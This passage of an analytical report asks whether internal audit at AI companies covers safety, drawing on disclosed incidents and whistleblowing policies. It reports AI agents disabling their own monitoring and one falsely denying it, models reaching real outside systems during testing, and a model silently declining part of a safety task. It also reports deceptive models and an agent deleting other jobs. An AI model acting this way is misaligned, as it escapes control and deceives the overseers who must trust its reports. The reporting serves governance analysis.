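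Anthropic had a Claude model search all the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that remained and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low, because the earlier report hadn't considered these platforms.

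A reviewer can test every claim in a risk report and still miss something the report leaves out. Internal auditors normally start from a list of everything in the company they might examine, so they might have noticed the platforms, though they could also have left the platforms off that list.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's descriptions of several other failures. The table shows how some of Anthropic's problems surfaced.

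| Problem | How it came to light |
| --- | --- |
| Contractors used models outside their assigned work | An outside tip in April 2026 |
| Training data included transcripts that filters should have removed | Anthropic was investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model |
| A model declined part of a safety research task without making this clear | Anthropic manually reviewed its notebook three days later |
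| An employee's AI agents ran without monitoring | An agent accidentally deleted other jobs on the same computers |
| The February report miscounted a survey answer | METR's review |

The second problem in the table had gone unnoticed for several generations of models. Anthropic also believed it had removed almost all the causes of models' private reasoning being exposed to grading, then found that its training process had exposed it again. Internal auditors routinely check whether a control still works and whether an earlier fix lasted. These accounts don't show whether anyone independent of the training teams made these checks at Anthropic.

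Anthropic also chose what to disclose. Mowshowitz credits the company for these disclosures on the assumption that it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The disclosure prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to search more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and it found that some of its models had also reached real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, counts three incidents that the company reported itself and one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

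US Representative Casar (2026) noted in a letter to Anthropic that one incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for or told him how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment. An internal auditor with a mandate covering safety could get the logs and the count from the company and report to the directors in private.

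Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. It gave a Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident entirely. The review also showed that senior people had disagreed about raising one of the risk ratings.

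Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model had more access to internal records than METR, but Anthropic built it, set its task and decided what to do with its answer. Its output acknowledged this conflict of interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it.

### Breaches that outsiders allege

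Outsiders have also found apparent breaches by comparing companies' frameworks with their releases. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked.

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex after rating its cybersecurity ability as "High", which the group believes should have triggered extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.
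- **Google** released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations. It first said that earlier evaluations applied, and later that it had done additional ones.
- **xAI** released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on a test where its framework set a limit of 50%. It said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

Gallagher complains that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. Internal auditors could settle them for the board, though not for the public. None of the replies Gallagher reports mentions an internal auditor. This is weak evidence that no internal auditor had checked, since a company accused of breaking its rules has good reason to mention an independent check.

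Gallagher also argues that audits achieve little if the standards are weak, and gives the example of the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Gallagher says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows this framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

### OpenAI's agents and its shelved model

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

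OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey give the clearest public description of who handles such incidents. OpenAI says it has formal plans for AI safety incidents, with response leads and staff on call. It lists its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams as the ones that coordinate, but does not mention internal audit.

That omission is weak evidence about whether internal audit covers safety. Internal auditors don't normally help contain an emergency. They might review why the monitoring failed months later, and their report would go to the directors and stay confidential. Published incidents also leave out any problem that auditors found early enough to prevent harm.

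The evidence is also weaker because OpenAI was still recruiting leaders for its new audit team in August 2026, after most of the 19 cases had happened. The team may have started reviewing those cases since then.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence that its safety tests can affect a release. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

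Jain is part of management, so this was a management check that worked. The explanation doesn't show whether OpenAI's executives or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee made the final decision, or whether anyone independent examined the tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An internal auditor could ask whether the company had held both models to the same standard.

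### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

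The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Other evidence makes parts of both accounts plausible. In its survey answers, OpenAI says METR had early access to one of its models and the two were running a longer pilot on risks from automated research and loss of control. Some employees must therefore have had official reasons to talk to METR. OpenAI also says outside evaluators need its approval to publish findings from before a release, so it evidently had rules on what information could leave the company. The public record doesn't show whether the three broke those rules.

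If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about whether employees can safely raise doubts, but if the researchers are right, employees risk their jobs when they give outside evaluators the information they need. Either way, METR depends partly on employees whom OpenAI's managers can dismiss. The IIA's standards protect a chief audit executive better, because the board must authorise that person's removal.

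### Who receives a safety concern

Whistleblowing policies give employees another way to reach the board. The Future of Life Institute asked companies who oversees their whistleblowing function. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered, and none of them chose the option "Board/Audit Committee". Google DeepMind skipped the whistleblowing questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year. The index doesn't cover Microsoft.

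| Company | Who oversees or receives safety concerns | Internal audit or audit committee named? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The board, the legal and compliance department, and human resources; employees can also go to the chief compliance or risk officer, an outside party or the authorities | No |
| Anthropic | For breaches of its scaling policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director is among the recipients if the report is about the officer | No |
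| Meta | Under a planned procedure, an "internal governance function", the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | No |
| Google | Not given in the 2026 survey | Not given |
| Microsoft | The company's existing channels for reporting concerns, under its 2025 framework | No |

Meta doesn't define its "internal governance function". The phrase probably doesn't mean internal audit, because Meta would likely have used that term. The other two recipients appear to be managers responsible for AI. The Future of Life Institute also says that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines its whistleblowing policy.

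OpenAI didn't name internal audit in its survey answers, but the omission is less informative because the survey's list of possible report recipients didn't include internal audit, so a company would have had to add it under "Other". OpenAI did list a board member or board committee as a recipient, which could be the audit committee.

Whistleblowing investigators have some of internal audit's independence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the institute that theirs can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. However, they mostly depend on complaints, so they can miss problems that employees don't know about, such as a filter being off.

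The policies also cover different subjects. Anthropic and Meta said theirs explicitly cover misleading statements to regulators, the public or outside evaluators about AI capabilities. OpenAI didn't select that option, but did select pressure to suppress safety concerns.

The law is much clearer for accounting. The audit committee of a company listed in the United States must have a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, and employees must be able to use it anonymously. This applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and to Anthropic since its listing. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has overstated its revenue is therefore guaranteed a way to complain to the audit committee. An employee who thinks a colleague has overstated the result of a safety test can report a breach of the scaling policy, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the report itself will reach the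 committee.
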